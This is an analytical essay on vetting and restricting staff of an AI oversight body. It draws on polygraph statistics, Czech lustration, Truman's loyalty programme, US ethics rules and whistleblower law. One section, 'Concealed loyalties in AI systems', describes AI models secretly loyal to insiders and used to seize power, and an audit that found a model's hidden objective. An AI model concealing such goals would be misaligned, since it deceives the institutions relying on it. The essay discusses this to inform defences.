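The probability that someone who fails a test is compromised depends on three rates: the share of compromised people the test flags (sensitivity), the share of sound people it flags by mistake (the false positive rate), and the share of the tested group who are compromised (the base rate). When the base rate is low, that probability can be below 1 per cent even if the test has 80 per cent sensitivity.

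A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily changes while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an American review of the evidence, calculates the results of testing 10,000 hypothetical government employees, 10 of them spies, at two settings.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Share of those failing who are spies |
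|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 2 | 1,598 of 9,990 (16%) | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 of 9,990 (0.4%) | 5% |

At the suspicious setting, investigators have to find 8 spies among 1,606 people. The lenient setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of the employees correctly but misses most of the spies. (A test that simply passed everyone would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.)

A real polygraph would probably be less accurate than the National Research Council assumed. The council used an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar has a 90 per cent chance of looking more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person, but it found a median of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data. Nearly all the research concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and the council expected lower accuracy when examiners ask employees vague questions about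 whether they have ever revealed a secret.

The share of guilty people among those tested matters more than the quality of the test. If police gave the same polygraph to 10,000 suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold for failing. A detective's good experience with the polygraph is no reason to use it on a whole workforce, where a much smaller share of people is likely to be guilty.

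The National Research Council accepted that polygraphs may deter some spies and frighten others into confessing, though only while people believe the test works. It worried more about agencies that treated a pass as clearing someone of suspicion. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow while working for the FBI, and the council thought that three polygraph tests over 15 years would probably not have exposed him before he did serious damage. Failing could also seriously harm innocent people. At one point the CIA had several hundred officers with unresolved results, and some of their careers stalled for years.

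The council advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee. The Energy Department later cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

### Two checks on 200 people

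Suppose 2 of the 200 staff in the hypothetical body secretly serve someone else. The leadership gives everyone a screening test with 80 per cent sensitivity and a 16 per cent false positive rate. On average, the test flags 1.6 of the 2 compromised people and 31.7 of the other 198. Each of the roughly 33 people flagged therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, but a panel deciding on the balance of probabilities would need more than 50 per cent.

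The same test would flag 32 people even if nobody in the body were compromised. Leaders who see 33 people fail can't tell whether the body has two infiltrators or none, but they may well believe they have uncovered a network.

It can do much better by then searching the financial records of those who failed. Suppose this search also has 80 per cent sensitivity, but a false positive rate of only 5 per cent.

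| Checks | Compromised staff flagged | Sound staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test alone | 1.6 of 2 | 31.7 of 198 | 5% |
| Both, if independent | 1.3 of 2 | 1.6 of 198 | 45% |
| Both, if half the sound staff who failed the test also fail the search | 1.3 of 2 | 15.8 of 198 | 7% |

If the two checks are independent, the records search clears about 30 sound people, which saves roughly 1,800 hours at 60 hours per full investigation. But it also clears some compromised people. Only 64 per cent of all compromised people fail both checks, and the chance of finding both infiltrators falls from 64 to 41 per cent. Even someone who fails both checks is slightly more likely to be sound than compromised, so the panel still needs evidence of something the person did.

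Someone with no hidden loyalty or conflict of interest who fails one check is often more likely than other such people to fail a second, which means the two checks are not independent. A nervous evaluator may fail a polygraph and then seem evasive in an interview, and two informants may be repeating the same rumour. An investigator who knows that someone has already failed a check may read an ordinary bank transfer as a bribe. The National Research Council warned that polygraph examiners who see a colleague's verdict will agree more often but probably be less accurate. The leadership should therefore choose checks that rely on different kinds of evidence, and keep the result of the first from whoever carries out the second.

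These percentages are assumptions. Nobody seems to have measured how well any check detects a concealed loyalty to an AI developer, which is a reason to trust such checks less than the table might suggest.

### The Czech registers

An informer file compiled by the officers who ran the network seems much better evidence than a polygraph chart. Czechoslovakia's 1991 lustration law relied on the registers of the StB, the communist secret police. The Czech Constitutional Court's *Overview of the most important legal regulations* (1992) reproduces the ruling in which its predecessor, the Czechoslovak court, examined how reliable those registers were.

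By September 1992 the interior ministry had issued 168,928 certificates, and 15,424 of them recorded that the person fell under the law. Of those people, 4,061 were in a category of "confidants", candidates for secret collaboration and some other secret contacts. The judges struck this category from the law. They found that StB officers had opened such files on people they hoped to recruit, without any written commitment and sometimes without the person's knowledge, and that some officers had made entries just to look busy.

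Most of the evidence that could have separated real collaborators from the others was gone. In the two months after the regime began to collapse, the StB had discarded 9,176 of its 13,346 files on confidants and 2,643 of its 3,913 files on candidates. A commission had ruled on about 300 petitions from people who said they were wrongly listed, and had found conscious collaboration in only 13. Being listed was therefore a poor basis for keeping anyone out of a job, although the rulings don't show that 96 per cent of the category was innocent, because innocent people had more reason to petition and some guilty people may have been cleared because their files were missing.

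The court upheld the law's use of the registers for people listed as agents or informers. These people had normally signed a commitment or agreed aloud, their handlers met them at least every three months, and a superior reviewed their work each year. But the court learned this from the StB's own manuals and from former StB officers. An officer who invented a candidate to impress his superior could also have exaggerated what an informer told him. Radio Prague's *Czech court upholds validity of anti-Communist screening law* notes that the StB may have doctored some of the files it left behind. Kosař (2008), in *Lustration and Lapse of Time*, takes a more favourable view and presumes that the 1992 ruling cured the law's worst excesses.

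A wrongly listed person could find it very hard to prove the mistake. One man in Slovakia sued over his listing and asked the court to call former StB officers as witnesses, according to the case report on the legal site Lexploria. The Slovak courts expected him to show that the StB had broken its own rules, which were secret. In *Turek v. Slovakia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights held that this burden was unrealistic.

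An AI oversight body could face a similar problem if a developer's spreadsheet of "friendly" officials leaked. A lobbyist might have added an evaluator's name after one pleasant conversation, or to show his manager that he had good contacts. Before treating the list as evidence, investigators should find out who made the entry and why, whether the evaluator knew about it, and whether she did anything for the company.

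### The American loyalty programme

In March 1947 President Truman ordered a loyalty investigation of every civilian employee of the US government. About 150 agency boards heard the cases. Much of the evidence was that an employee belonged to, or sympathised with, an organisation the attorney general had listed as subversive. *A Culture of Secrecy*, a history from a US commission on government secrecy, reports that the list of March 1948 named 71 organisations and eleven schools. The list included the Ku Klux Klan and the Dante Alighieri Society as well as real communist fronts, and officials conceded in the regulation that many members might be loyal.

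Truman said in a 1947 statement (Truman Library website) that membership in a suspect organization would not automatically lead to dismissal. But Rackow (1961) found in *The Federal Loyalty Program* that guilt by association emerged in practice. The accused often could not learn who had denounced them, and in many cases the board members did not know either, so nobody at the hearing could ask whether the informant had a grudge.

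The boards screened more than five million people between 1947 and 1956, according to the Truman Library's *Truman’s Loyalty Program*, which estimates that 2,700 were dismissed and 12,000 resigned. That is about one dismissal for every 1,850 people screened. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) gives the same number of dismissals and concludes that the investigations "caught not a single spy".

At least one case, that of Joseph Petersen of the National Security Agency, may be an exception. U.S. News & World Report's *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Employ* credits President Eisenhower's later recheck of federal workers with exposing Petersen, who pleaded guilty to misusing classified information and received seven years in prison. He had passed secrets to the Dutch, so a list of communist organisations would not have pointed to him. The magazine called his case one of many, but "security risk" was a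 very broad label under Eisenhower. Of the 8,008 people whom the Civil Service Commission counted as removed security risks, 5,912 had left for reasons unrelated to loyalty, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*.

The programme's defenders had a real danger to point to, since Soviet agents had worked inside the US government in the 1940s. Some may have been among the 12,000 who resigned, and the programme may have deterred others from applying. Neither effect is possible to measure now. The FBI caught Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst, by following a lead from decrypted Soviet cables, which pointed to a particular person. (Appeal courts later overturned her convictions because of how the FBI had gathered evidence and arrested her.)

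Denunciations from politicians were no more reliable. Before Truman's programme began, Congressman Martin Dies sent the attorney general the names of 1,121 employees he called disloyal, and the government dismissed two of them. Members of Congress suspected a whitewash, but when Dies later named 39 people who he said worked for the Treasury or the Post Office, only one did.

Truman's government also lowered the standard of proof. From 1951 a board could rule against an employee if it had a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty, whereas before it had needed reasonable grounds to believe the person was disloyal. John Service, a diplomat whom the State Department had cleared four times, lost his job under the lower standard, although the Supreme Court later overturned his dismissal. A lower standard can catch more spies, but when there are so few among millions of employees, nearly all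 the additional people it catches are innocent.

The sociologist Edward Shils wrote in 1956 that US security vetting assumed spies were mainly ideological sympathisers, people open to blackmail or personal influence, and careless talkers. Later spies such as Aldrich Ames of the CIA, who sold secrets for money, did not fit these categories. The new leaders of an AI oversight body could make the same mistake by treating everyone who signed an open letter about AI risk as loyal to the old minister, or everyone who spoke at a developer's conference as loyal to the industry.

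### Declared interests

Conflicts of interest are easier to find than hidden loyalties because most people will disclose them if the form asks clear questions. Besides shares, former employers and job offers, the form should ask about stock options, units in private companies that the person cannot yet sell, a spouse's holdings, and anyone who has funded the person's salary, fellowship or research in the past few years.

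The leadership can check some of the answers on the form by asking each developer whether anyone on the staff list holds its shares or has an offer from it. If an answer is false, a panel can then prove misconduct, even if nobody can prove where the person's loyalty lies. A developer could also use an undeclared payment to blackmail an evaluator, which is the danger that Nalepa describes.

Funders are harder to assess, because the money may pass through several organisations. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traces such a chain to Benjamin Buchanan, an adviser in the Biden White House. Georgetown University continued to pay his salary, and the government reimbursed the university. His research centre there received almost all its money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose main funders were Dustin Moskovitz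 and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic later supported those limits.

Senator Ted Cruz had argued in 2024 that such arrangements let AI companies influence policy from inside the government. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The article concedes that the ties don't show donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. Its evidence of Anthropic's position also comes from a 2025 letter, written after Biden had left office. The connection was worth declaring, but it does little to show whether Buchanan would have given different advice without it.

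Interests also change, so staff should update their declarations at least once a year. Moskovitz, for example, moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A declaration written in 2021 would have been misleading by then.

### Why past employers reveal so little

Ties to developers are too common among staff of AI oversight bodies to be a useful sign of hidden loyalties, whereas in most government offices a past job with a company under examination is unusual enough to be informative.

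Suppose 45 of the hypothetical body's 60 specialists have worked for a developer or taken its funding, including both compromised people. Checking for such ties would flag both, a sensitivity of 100 per cent, but it would also flag 43 of the 58 sound specialists, a false positive rate of 74 per cent. Finding a tie would raise the chance that a specialist is compromised only from 3.3 to 4.4 per cent. If only 5 of the 60 had such ties, again including both compromised people, finding one would raise the chance to 40 per cent.

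A past job also doesn't show which way someone leans. One former employee may hope to return, while another may have resigned in anger and be too harsh on the company's models. Past employment, which was apparently the objection to Collin Burns, is therefore weak evidence unless something more specific accompanies it. Investigators can check, for example, whether an evaluator still has $300,000 in shares or sent a former colleague the questions for next week's test.

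### Insiders at AI companies

Court records describe a few insiders who took secrets from AI companies. The best documented is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. According to the federal indictment, he copied material about the company's AI computing systems into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded hundreds of files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. During that time, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer and he founded his own company, but he didn't tell Google about the offer or the company.

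Google noticed another upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month the company learned that he had appeared at an investors' conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his start-up. It then searched its older logs and found the earlier uploads. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge so he would appear to be in the office while he was in China. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

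In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The company said it had discovered the copying through its security logs. These allegations in a civil suit are much weaker evidence than the verdict against Ding.

In both cases the evidence came from records of what the person did with files. Ding's uploads went unnoticed for more than a year, which shows that logs help only if someone reads them. The investigator's first conversation with him shows that it is dangerous to rely on a suspect's explanation, although Google found the rest within weeks.

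Both men came from China, and some leaders might respond by suspecting everyone with a similar background. AI companies employ so many Chinese engineers that screening by nationality, like screening by past employment, would flag many innocent people for each thief. Dismissing someone because of their nationality would also usually be unlawful.

Neither case involved an evaluator who hid a dangerous result to help a developer. Such an evaluator might never copy a file, so investigators would have a better chance of finding her by having a colleague repeat a sample of her tests.

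### Checking the people who check

Reviewers can have incentives to misjudge cases. If a reviewer clears someone who later turns out to be a spy, the mistake is likely to become public, but if he fails a loyal employee, it may never come to light. Members of Truman's loyalty boards also had to pass a loyalty check themselves, as Rackow points out, so a member known for leniency had reason to worry. In Czechoslovakia the court found that the commission ruling on the StB's confidants was not independent, partly because the interior and defence ministers and the head of the security service had chosen some of its members.

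An outside auditor can measure reviewers' accuracy by adding invented cases. For example, she might remove the names from all 200 declaration files and mix in 20 invented ones, 10 of which contain signs of a hidden payment. If the reviewers spot 6 of those 10 and wrongly flag 3 of the 10 clean ones, their sensitivity is about 60 per cent and their false positive rate about 30 per cent. Ten files of each kind give only a rough estimate. But if 198 of the body's 200 staff are sound, a false positive rate anywhere near 30 per cent would mean that about 59 of them were wrongly flagged, and the leadership should stop the review and retrain the reviewers before anyone receives a notice.

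Reviewers should file their own declarations with someone outside the oversight body, and the computer system should log every personnel file they open. Otherwise a disloyal reviewer could clear an ally or find out what investigators know about him.

People also adapt to a test once they know what it looks for. In 1778 the Continental Congress required American officers and officials to swear loyalty. Rackow reports that the oath was judged a failure because the traitors of the period had sworn it. Benedict Arnold was one of them. Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

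Praise for the new policy is the loyalty test that staff at an AI body can most easily learn to pass. Suppose two of the body's 200 staff secretly serve a developer and are careful to applaud the new minister, while 40 of the other 198 openly disagree with him about release schedules. A reviewer who treats disagreement as a warning sign will flag those 40 and miss both infiltrators. By the next review, most of the 40 will have learned to applaud too, and they will no longer tell the minister when a safety test is too weak.

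## Measures short of removal

An evaluator who fails two independent checks may still be slightly more likely to be sound than compromised. A panel could not fairly dismiss her on that evidence, but few directors would leave her in sole charge of testing a dangerous model. In such cases, a limited restriction will often do less harm than removing her or doing nothing.

How often restricting an evaluator's access is the best choice depends on how well the restriction works. In the earlier comparison of expected losses, removing a sound evaluator lost the body a year of work, and keeping an unsound one did as much harm as losing three years. Suppose restricting her access reduces that harm to a fifth, but loses a fifth of a year's work if she is sound. If p is the chance that she is unsound, the expected loss in years is 0.2 × (1 − p) + 0.6 × p. This is smaller than the expected loss from leaving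 her alone if p is above about 8 per cent, and smaller than the expected loss from removing her if p is below about 57 per cent. If the leadership could only keep or remove people, it would do best to remove everyone for whom p is above 25 per cent.

A weaker restriction is worth using in fewer cases. If it prevented half the harm and lost 30 per cent of a year's work, it would be the best choice only when the chance of harm is between about 17 and 32 per cent. Leaders should therefore work out exactly what they fear someone might do before restricting them.

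### From disclosure to suspension

The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* sorts the US rules on officials' finances into disclosure, disqualification (recusal) and divestiture (selling the holdings). These measures suit a known conflict of interest, but suspected misconduct or a hidden loyalty calls for stronger ones.

| Measure, mildest first | What it prevents | What it costs | How it can become a disguised dismissal |
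|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Secret payments, and the blackmail they make possible | A few hours a year and some privacy | Leaders demand more and more detail from critics, or leak it |
| Recusal | Influence over particular decisions | Colleagues' time to cover those decisions | Leaders widen it until little work remains |
| Sale of holdings | A financial stake in the result | Possibly a poor price | Leaders set a deadline she cannot meet |
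| Reassignment | Any part in the sensitive work | Her expertise in that work | The new post is trivial or in a distant city |
| Reduced access | Copying or altering sensitive material | Slower work, and colleagues' time to supervise | She cannot do her job and then gets a poor rating for it |
| Suspension with pay | Most harm she could do from inside | All her work, while her salary continues | It drags on until she finds another job |

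The leadership should choose the mildest measure that would prevent the harm it fears. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer can sell them and keep working. If investigators suspect that she is sending test questions to that developer, selling the shares would not prevent leaks, but the leadership could have her analyse old results while a colleague handles the questions. Suspension makes sense mainly when someone could destroy evidence or do something irreversible, and it may no longer be needed once investigators have copied the logs.

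Under the US Administrative Leave Act of 2016, an agency must consider milder options, such as giving an employee other duties, before sending her home during an investigation. The first period of investigative leave can last at most 30 working days, but the agency can extend it.

Any of the six measures can pressure someone into resigning without a finding against her. Courts in many countries can treat a resignation as a dismissal if the employer made the job intolerable (constructive dismissal), but she has to resign first and then prove that the employer did so. It is better to give each restriction a written reason, an end date and a named person outside her line of management who can lift it.

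An outsider can also check whether restrictions fall disproportionately on staff who disagree with the minister. Suppose 40 of the hypothetical body's 200 staff openly disagree with the minister, and the leadership restricts 12 people. If disagreement played no part, about two or three of the 12 should come from the 40. If nine do, the leadership should explain the disparity, even if each restriction looked reasonable by itself.

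### A director who came from a laboratory

Recusal is hardest when the person recused is in charge. Suppose the new director of a US testing centre resigned from an AI laboratory two months before taking the job, and the centre tests that laboratory's models.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), for one year after resigning from an employer, an official must stay out of any matter involving specific parties if that employer is one of them and a reasonable person would be likely to question his impartiality. A government ethics page, *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, lists a pending case, a contract and a permit as examples of such matters, and says that a general rulemaking is not one. A test of one company's model would almost certainly count, but guidance for all developers would not.

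Shares are a more serious problem. The United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) makes it a crime for an official to take a substantial part in a particular matter in which he knows that he, his spouse or his minor child has a financial interest. The ban also applies if the interest belongs to an organisation with which he is negotiating for a job, so it covers a director who asks about returning to his former laboratory. The official who appointed him can waive the ban in writing beforehand, but only for an interest too small to be likely to affect his work. The law also covers some matters that involve no specific parties, probably including a testing standard that affects only a handful of leading developers.

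| Decision | Left within the past year, no financial tie | Still holds shares |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the laboratory's own model | Leaves to others | Leaves to others |
| Comparing its model with a competitor's | Leaves to others | Leaves to others |
| Testing only a competitor's model | Can take part | Leaves to others if the result would directly affect his shares |
| Writing a standard for the leading developers | Can take part | Probably leaves to others |
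| Budget, hiring and training | Can usually take part | Can usually take part |

A director with shares could therefore do little of the job. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited financial interests* lets an agency order him to sell them if he would otherwise have to avoid matters "so central or critical" to the job that he could not do it properly, or if nobody else could readily take over the work. He normally has at most 90 days to sell, may be able to defer the tax, and must stay out of the affected matters until the sale. Someone with units in a private company may have to wait longer than 90 days for a chance to sell.

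A laboratory can make matters worse for an employee leaving for government by giving him a special payment. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Overview* of the impartiality rules, he must stay out of the laboratory's affairs for two years if it paid him more than $10,000 because of a decision it made after learning about the government job. Payments under an established scheme that treats all leavers alike don't count, but a special decision to let his shares vest early probably would.

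If the director has no shares or special payment, he can still do most of his job. Suppose six of the 36 evaluations the hypothetical body can run each year are of his former laboratory's models. If evaluations take half his time, he loses about 8 per cent of his work for the remaining ten months. A deputy would decide whether to test those models, and would sign the results and answer the laboratory's complaints. On these matters the deputy should report to the director's superior, who should also decide the deputy's pay that year. Otherwise the director could still influence the results, because the deputy may want a promotion from him.

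Even a limited recusal can keep an official out of important work. Collin Burns had left OpenAI by August 2024, so when the Commerce Department chose him in April 2026, the one-year limit would have applied only to Anthropic. Two months later, the department put export controls on Anthropic's new models, and the centre's technical talks about them were perhaps its most important work of the summer. Burns would have had to leave those talks to a deputy. The White House therefore had a practical argument against appointing him, even with a recusal, though no published account says anyone made it.

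An agency can let an official work on a matter despite his past job if the government's interest in his help outweighs doubts about his impartiality. In one of the regulation's examples, a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission probably could not join a sensitive investigation of the brokerage she had just left, but she might review one of its routine filings. In another, a tax official whose child takes a junior job at a company he is auditing might finish the audit if it is nearly complete, he alone knows the case well, and others will review it. A small AI body could use similar reasoning for its only expert on some kind of test.

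The regulation also makes recusal less insulting, because an official's reputation for honesty is irrelevant and nobody has to question his character to keep him off a case. Under the regulation, political, religious or moral views are not grounds for recusal. However, an older advisory from the Office of Government Ethics suggests that staff ask for a ruling if a political association might raise doubts. That could cover an evaluator with close ties to an organisation whose complaint she is examining, but it would be a poor reason to take work away from everyone who disliked the new policy.

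An approved arrangement for managing a conflict of interest may not survive if outsiders cannot see it. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, Britain's public funder of high-risk research, took a job at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan 2026) reports that a government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards, yet five days after joining Anthropic Clifford announced that he would leave ARIA. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. Working for both at once is a much stronger conflict than having a past employer, so publishing the safeguards might not have saved the arrangement. But MPs were left asking for the assessments after the event, so a new director's recusal should be public on his first day.

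### Checking the work

Recusal and restricted access help only if the leadership knows which staff to doubt. Checks on the work apply to everyone, so they don't require an accusation and can also catch someone nobody suspected.

One such check is to have a second team repeat a sample of evaluations. Each of the hypothetical body's 36 evaluations takes 20 specialist-months, so repeating six in full would use a sixth of its evaluation team's year. Repeating only the tests for the most dangerous abilities, perhaps a quarter of the work, would use 30 specialist-months, slightly more than the body loses when two specialists leave. If the second team picks the six at random, an evaluator who falsified one of those tests in a single evaluation has a one-in-six chance of being caught, rising to about 60 per cent if she did it in five.

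If a second team repeats a test and gets a different result, that does not prove that anyone cheated. A model that completes a task 30 per cent of the time might succeed in 4 of one team's 20 attempts and 8 of the other's. The teams need to compare their settings and logs before they suspect each other. Most differences will probably be due to honest mistakes or chance. If the oversight body has no one free to repeat a specialised test, another country's institute could do it.

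A second safeguard is to require two people to approve each result before it leaves the body. The second signatory shouldn't work for the first. Requiring two signatures prevents one person from releasing a false result, but it also lets either of them block a true one, so the body should also require two signatures to withhold or change a finding. If the two can't agree within, say, three days, both should send their written reasons to the official who has to decide.

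Neither check is much use if the records disappear during the handover. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited public reports that the US testing centre had removed documentation. The original of a document taken off a website may still exist, and US law already forbids officials to destroy federal records without authorisation. But someone who later finds a gap will have trouble telling whether the records were removed routinely or to hide something.

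The outgoing and incoming leaders should agree to make a complete copy of test logs, drafts and correspondence. An inspector general or archivist could hold it, and nobody in the body should be able to alter it. The copy would need strong security. It would protect the new leadership if departing staff delete records, and the staff if someone later accuses them of doing so.

### Concealed loyalties in AI systems

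Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry that insiders could give AI systems concealed loyalties too. Such a system would seem to serve the institution that used it while working for somebody else. If governments and armies came to depend on systems like that, a small group could use them to seize power. Unlike a dishonest employee, a compromised system could be copied and work in many offices at once.

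The scenario assumes AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report appeared. Davidson and colleagues thought it would have been very difficult at the time to do this to a prominent system without anyone noticing, but they expected it to become easier as AI took over more of AI development. Nobody knows how likely the scenario is, and detection may improve as quickly. The danger is still serious enough to affect how a new leadership treats safety staff, who are among the people most likely to notice.

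Vetting an oversight body's staff would do little to reveal a disloyal model. Auditors have to examine the model itself, and their access to it may matter more than who they are. In one experiment, auditors who could see a model's training data found an objective that its makers had deliberately hidden, but auditors who could only query the model missed it. A testing centre that relies on developers' goodwill may not get access to training data.

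Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing development among separate teams, having several people review the code, and bringing in independent auditors. They concede that two people could conspire to defeat a review and that such controls slow the work. They worry most about senior insiders, especially company executives, so they want the controls to apply to these people too. For the same reason, they want strong protection for whistleblowers in case everything else fails. A new board that investigated junior researchers while exempting itself from the controls would leave the greater risk unaddressed.

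### Staff who report pressure

An evaluator who keeps her job after a review may still have a manager who wants a result softened. If she reports him, whether the law protects her depends mostly on where she works and what she reports.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop the largest AI models from punishing safety staff for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Staff can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. The biggest companies must also run an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would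 have dismissed her anyway.

These protections have considerable gaps because they cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude a contractor who runs the same tests and a product engineer who happens to see someone delete a result, although California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report illegal acts. Even covered employees may not be protected when they report pressure to soften a result, unless the result concerns a catastrophic risk or the change would make the company's public safety statements false.

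In the European Union, the AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports about breaches of the AI Act in November 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. An employer that dismisses someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. But reports about a danger that breaks no rule may not be protected. A researcher in San Francisco can use the channel, though she would struggle to enforce a European right against an employer in California. Because reports go to the AI Office, the channel is the wrong place to report pressure from the Office's own leaders. The Office's staff can report to the EU's anti-fraud office under separate rules.

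In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report security failures, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger from AI. They could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, which could order reinstatement and double back pay. Companies could not make staff sign these rights away, so they could not use exit agreements like OpenAI's old one to block such reports. The bill went to committee, and if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

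None of these laws does much for staff at the US testing centre, who rely on older rules for federal employees. Those rules protect reports of lawbreaking, abuse of authority and serious dangers to the public. Since 2012 they have also protected reports that research or technical information was censored, but only if the employee reasonably believes the censorship involves a breach of law or a similarly grave wrong. An evaluator who objects to a lawful decision to stop publishing would probably not be protected. The statute also excludes posts the government classes as policy-making, so staff in Schedule Policy/Career depend on whatever protection their own agency provides.

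The former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press evidently did not trust these protections. A new leadership could improve on the law by telling staff in writing that they may report pressure to the inspector general, including pressure from the leadership. It could also promise not to reassign, restrict or suspend anyone who makes such a report unless someone outside the body first approves the reasons.

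## Reinstating people who were removed

Even a fair panel will sometimes remove the wrong person, and a purge will usually remove many people wrongly. A removed person can return through an appeal, a court order or a new law.

An appeal body can reconsider the whole case, and can act quickly if the leadership sets it up before the first removals. A court mostly decides whether the employer obeyed the law, so it may reinstate someone without deciding whether she did what the employer alleged. A new law can readmit thousands of people at once, but it needs a political majority and may readmit some whom a careful review would have kept out.

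### What a return requires

Suppose the hypothetical body dismisses an evaluator for hiding a test result, and a year later an appeal panel finds that she had recorded it correctly. If the body has filled her post, it has to create another or move her successor to reinstate her. If she was on a fixed term, it may have ended, leaving her no post to claim. In *Peters v. Hobby* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government had wrongly removed a consultant over his loyalty and ordered officials to delete the loyalty finding from the government's records. It refused to reinstate him because his appointment would have expired in December 1953 anyway. Many AI specialists in government work on terms of two or three years, so they too could win their cases and still not be reinstated.

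A reinstated staff member needs her security clearance and access to unreleased models. The leadership can restore her computer account in an hour, but a new clearance may take months. If developers give the body access voluntarily, one may object to her testing its model, and the leadership would have to back her.

Back pay normally covers the salary a reinstated employee lost, less what they earned elsewhere. A fair calculation would add interest, pension contributions and any pay rises they missed. The leadership should also correct the employee's record and, if it announced the dismissal publicly, announce the return just as publicly.

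The hardest part of returning for a reinstated evaluator may be working with her colleagues, some of whom may have given evidence against her or been promoted in her absence. Sam Altman returned to OpenAI within days of his removal, partly because most of its employees had demanded it, but a junior evaluator will rarely have that support. She may prefer an equivalent post in another agency, and the leadership should offer her one without requiring her to take it.

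### Return by statute: West Germany

Article 131 of West Germany's 1949 constitution required parliament to settle the legal status of the several hundred thousand people who had been in public service on May 8, 1945, and had since lost their posts. Most had lost them because they had fled from the east, or because their office or the army no longer existed. A minority had been removed through denazification.

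Parliament passed the statute in April 1951 without a single vote against. It required public employers to reserve about a fifth of their posts for this group, and many of those still waiting drew a reduced salary. The statute excluded people whom the tribunals had placed in the top two categories of offender, and most former Gestapo staff. The first exclusion kept out few people, because the tribunals had by then classed most of those they found guilty as followers. (A companion law compensated and restored officials whom the Nazis had driven out.)

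In 2012 the federal justice ministry commissioned a study of its early decades, which the historian Manfred Görtemaker and the lawyer Christoph Safferling published as *Die Akte Rosenburg* in 2016. They examined 170 lawyers who had held senior posts there between 1949 and 1973, of whom 90 had belonged to the Nazi party and 34 to its paramilitary SA. The share of former party members among senior staff reached 77 per cent in 1957. The statute did not cause all of this, since the ministry had begun hiring experienced officials from the old Reich ministry before 1951.

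On one reading, West Germany needed the officials it reinstated. The new state had to draft a great deal of law quickly, and most lawyers who knew how had learned under the Nazis. Someone who qualified in 1946 had only 11 years' experience by 1957, which was little for a head of department. Leaving several hundred thousand former officials and soldiers without work or pensions might also have turned them against the new democracy. In practice, they mostly served it without open resistance.

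The other reading is that reform failed, and the strongest evidence for it comes from individual careers. Eduard Dreher had been a prosecutor at a Nazi special court in Innsbruck, where he sought death sentences for minor offences. He rose to a senior position in the ministry's criminal law department and worked on a 1968 law that included an obscure change to the punishment of accomplices. This shortened the time limit for prosecuting many people who had organised Nazi murders from their desks, and prosecutors had to drop major cases. Historians have not proved that Dreher intended this.

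The need for expertise explains why the ministry hired former party members, but not why it put someone with Dreher's record in charge of criminal law. Party membership is weak evidence of what a person did, as the tribunals' difficulties had shown, so the 77 per cent figure doesn't by itself prove that the ministry chose badly. The mistake was to treat a tribunal's category as conclusive. Parliament could have given most of these people a salary or a pension while requiring a check of past conduct for senior posts. An AI body that readmits a group of former staff could likewise restore their employment immediately and check the test logs of those who will again approve results.

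### A slow court order: John Service

John Service, the diplomat who lost his job under the lower standard of Truman's loyalty programme, was one of the State Department's leading specialists on China. In December 1951 the Loyalty Review Board, which ranked above the departments' own boards, found reasonable doubt about his loyalty. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the secretary of state dismissed him the same day without making his own decision on the evidence.

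In *Service v. Dulles* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the secretary of state's dismissal of a diplomat was invalid because it violated the State Department's own regulations. The government had relied partly on a statute that let the secretary dismiss any diplomat "in his absolute discretion". But the regulations required a decision on the complete file, and they did not allow the secretary to dismiss someone whom the department's board and the responsible deputy had cleared. The secretary could have written rules that left him wider powers, but he had to follow the rules in force.

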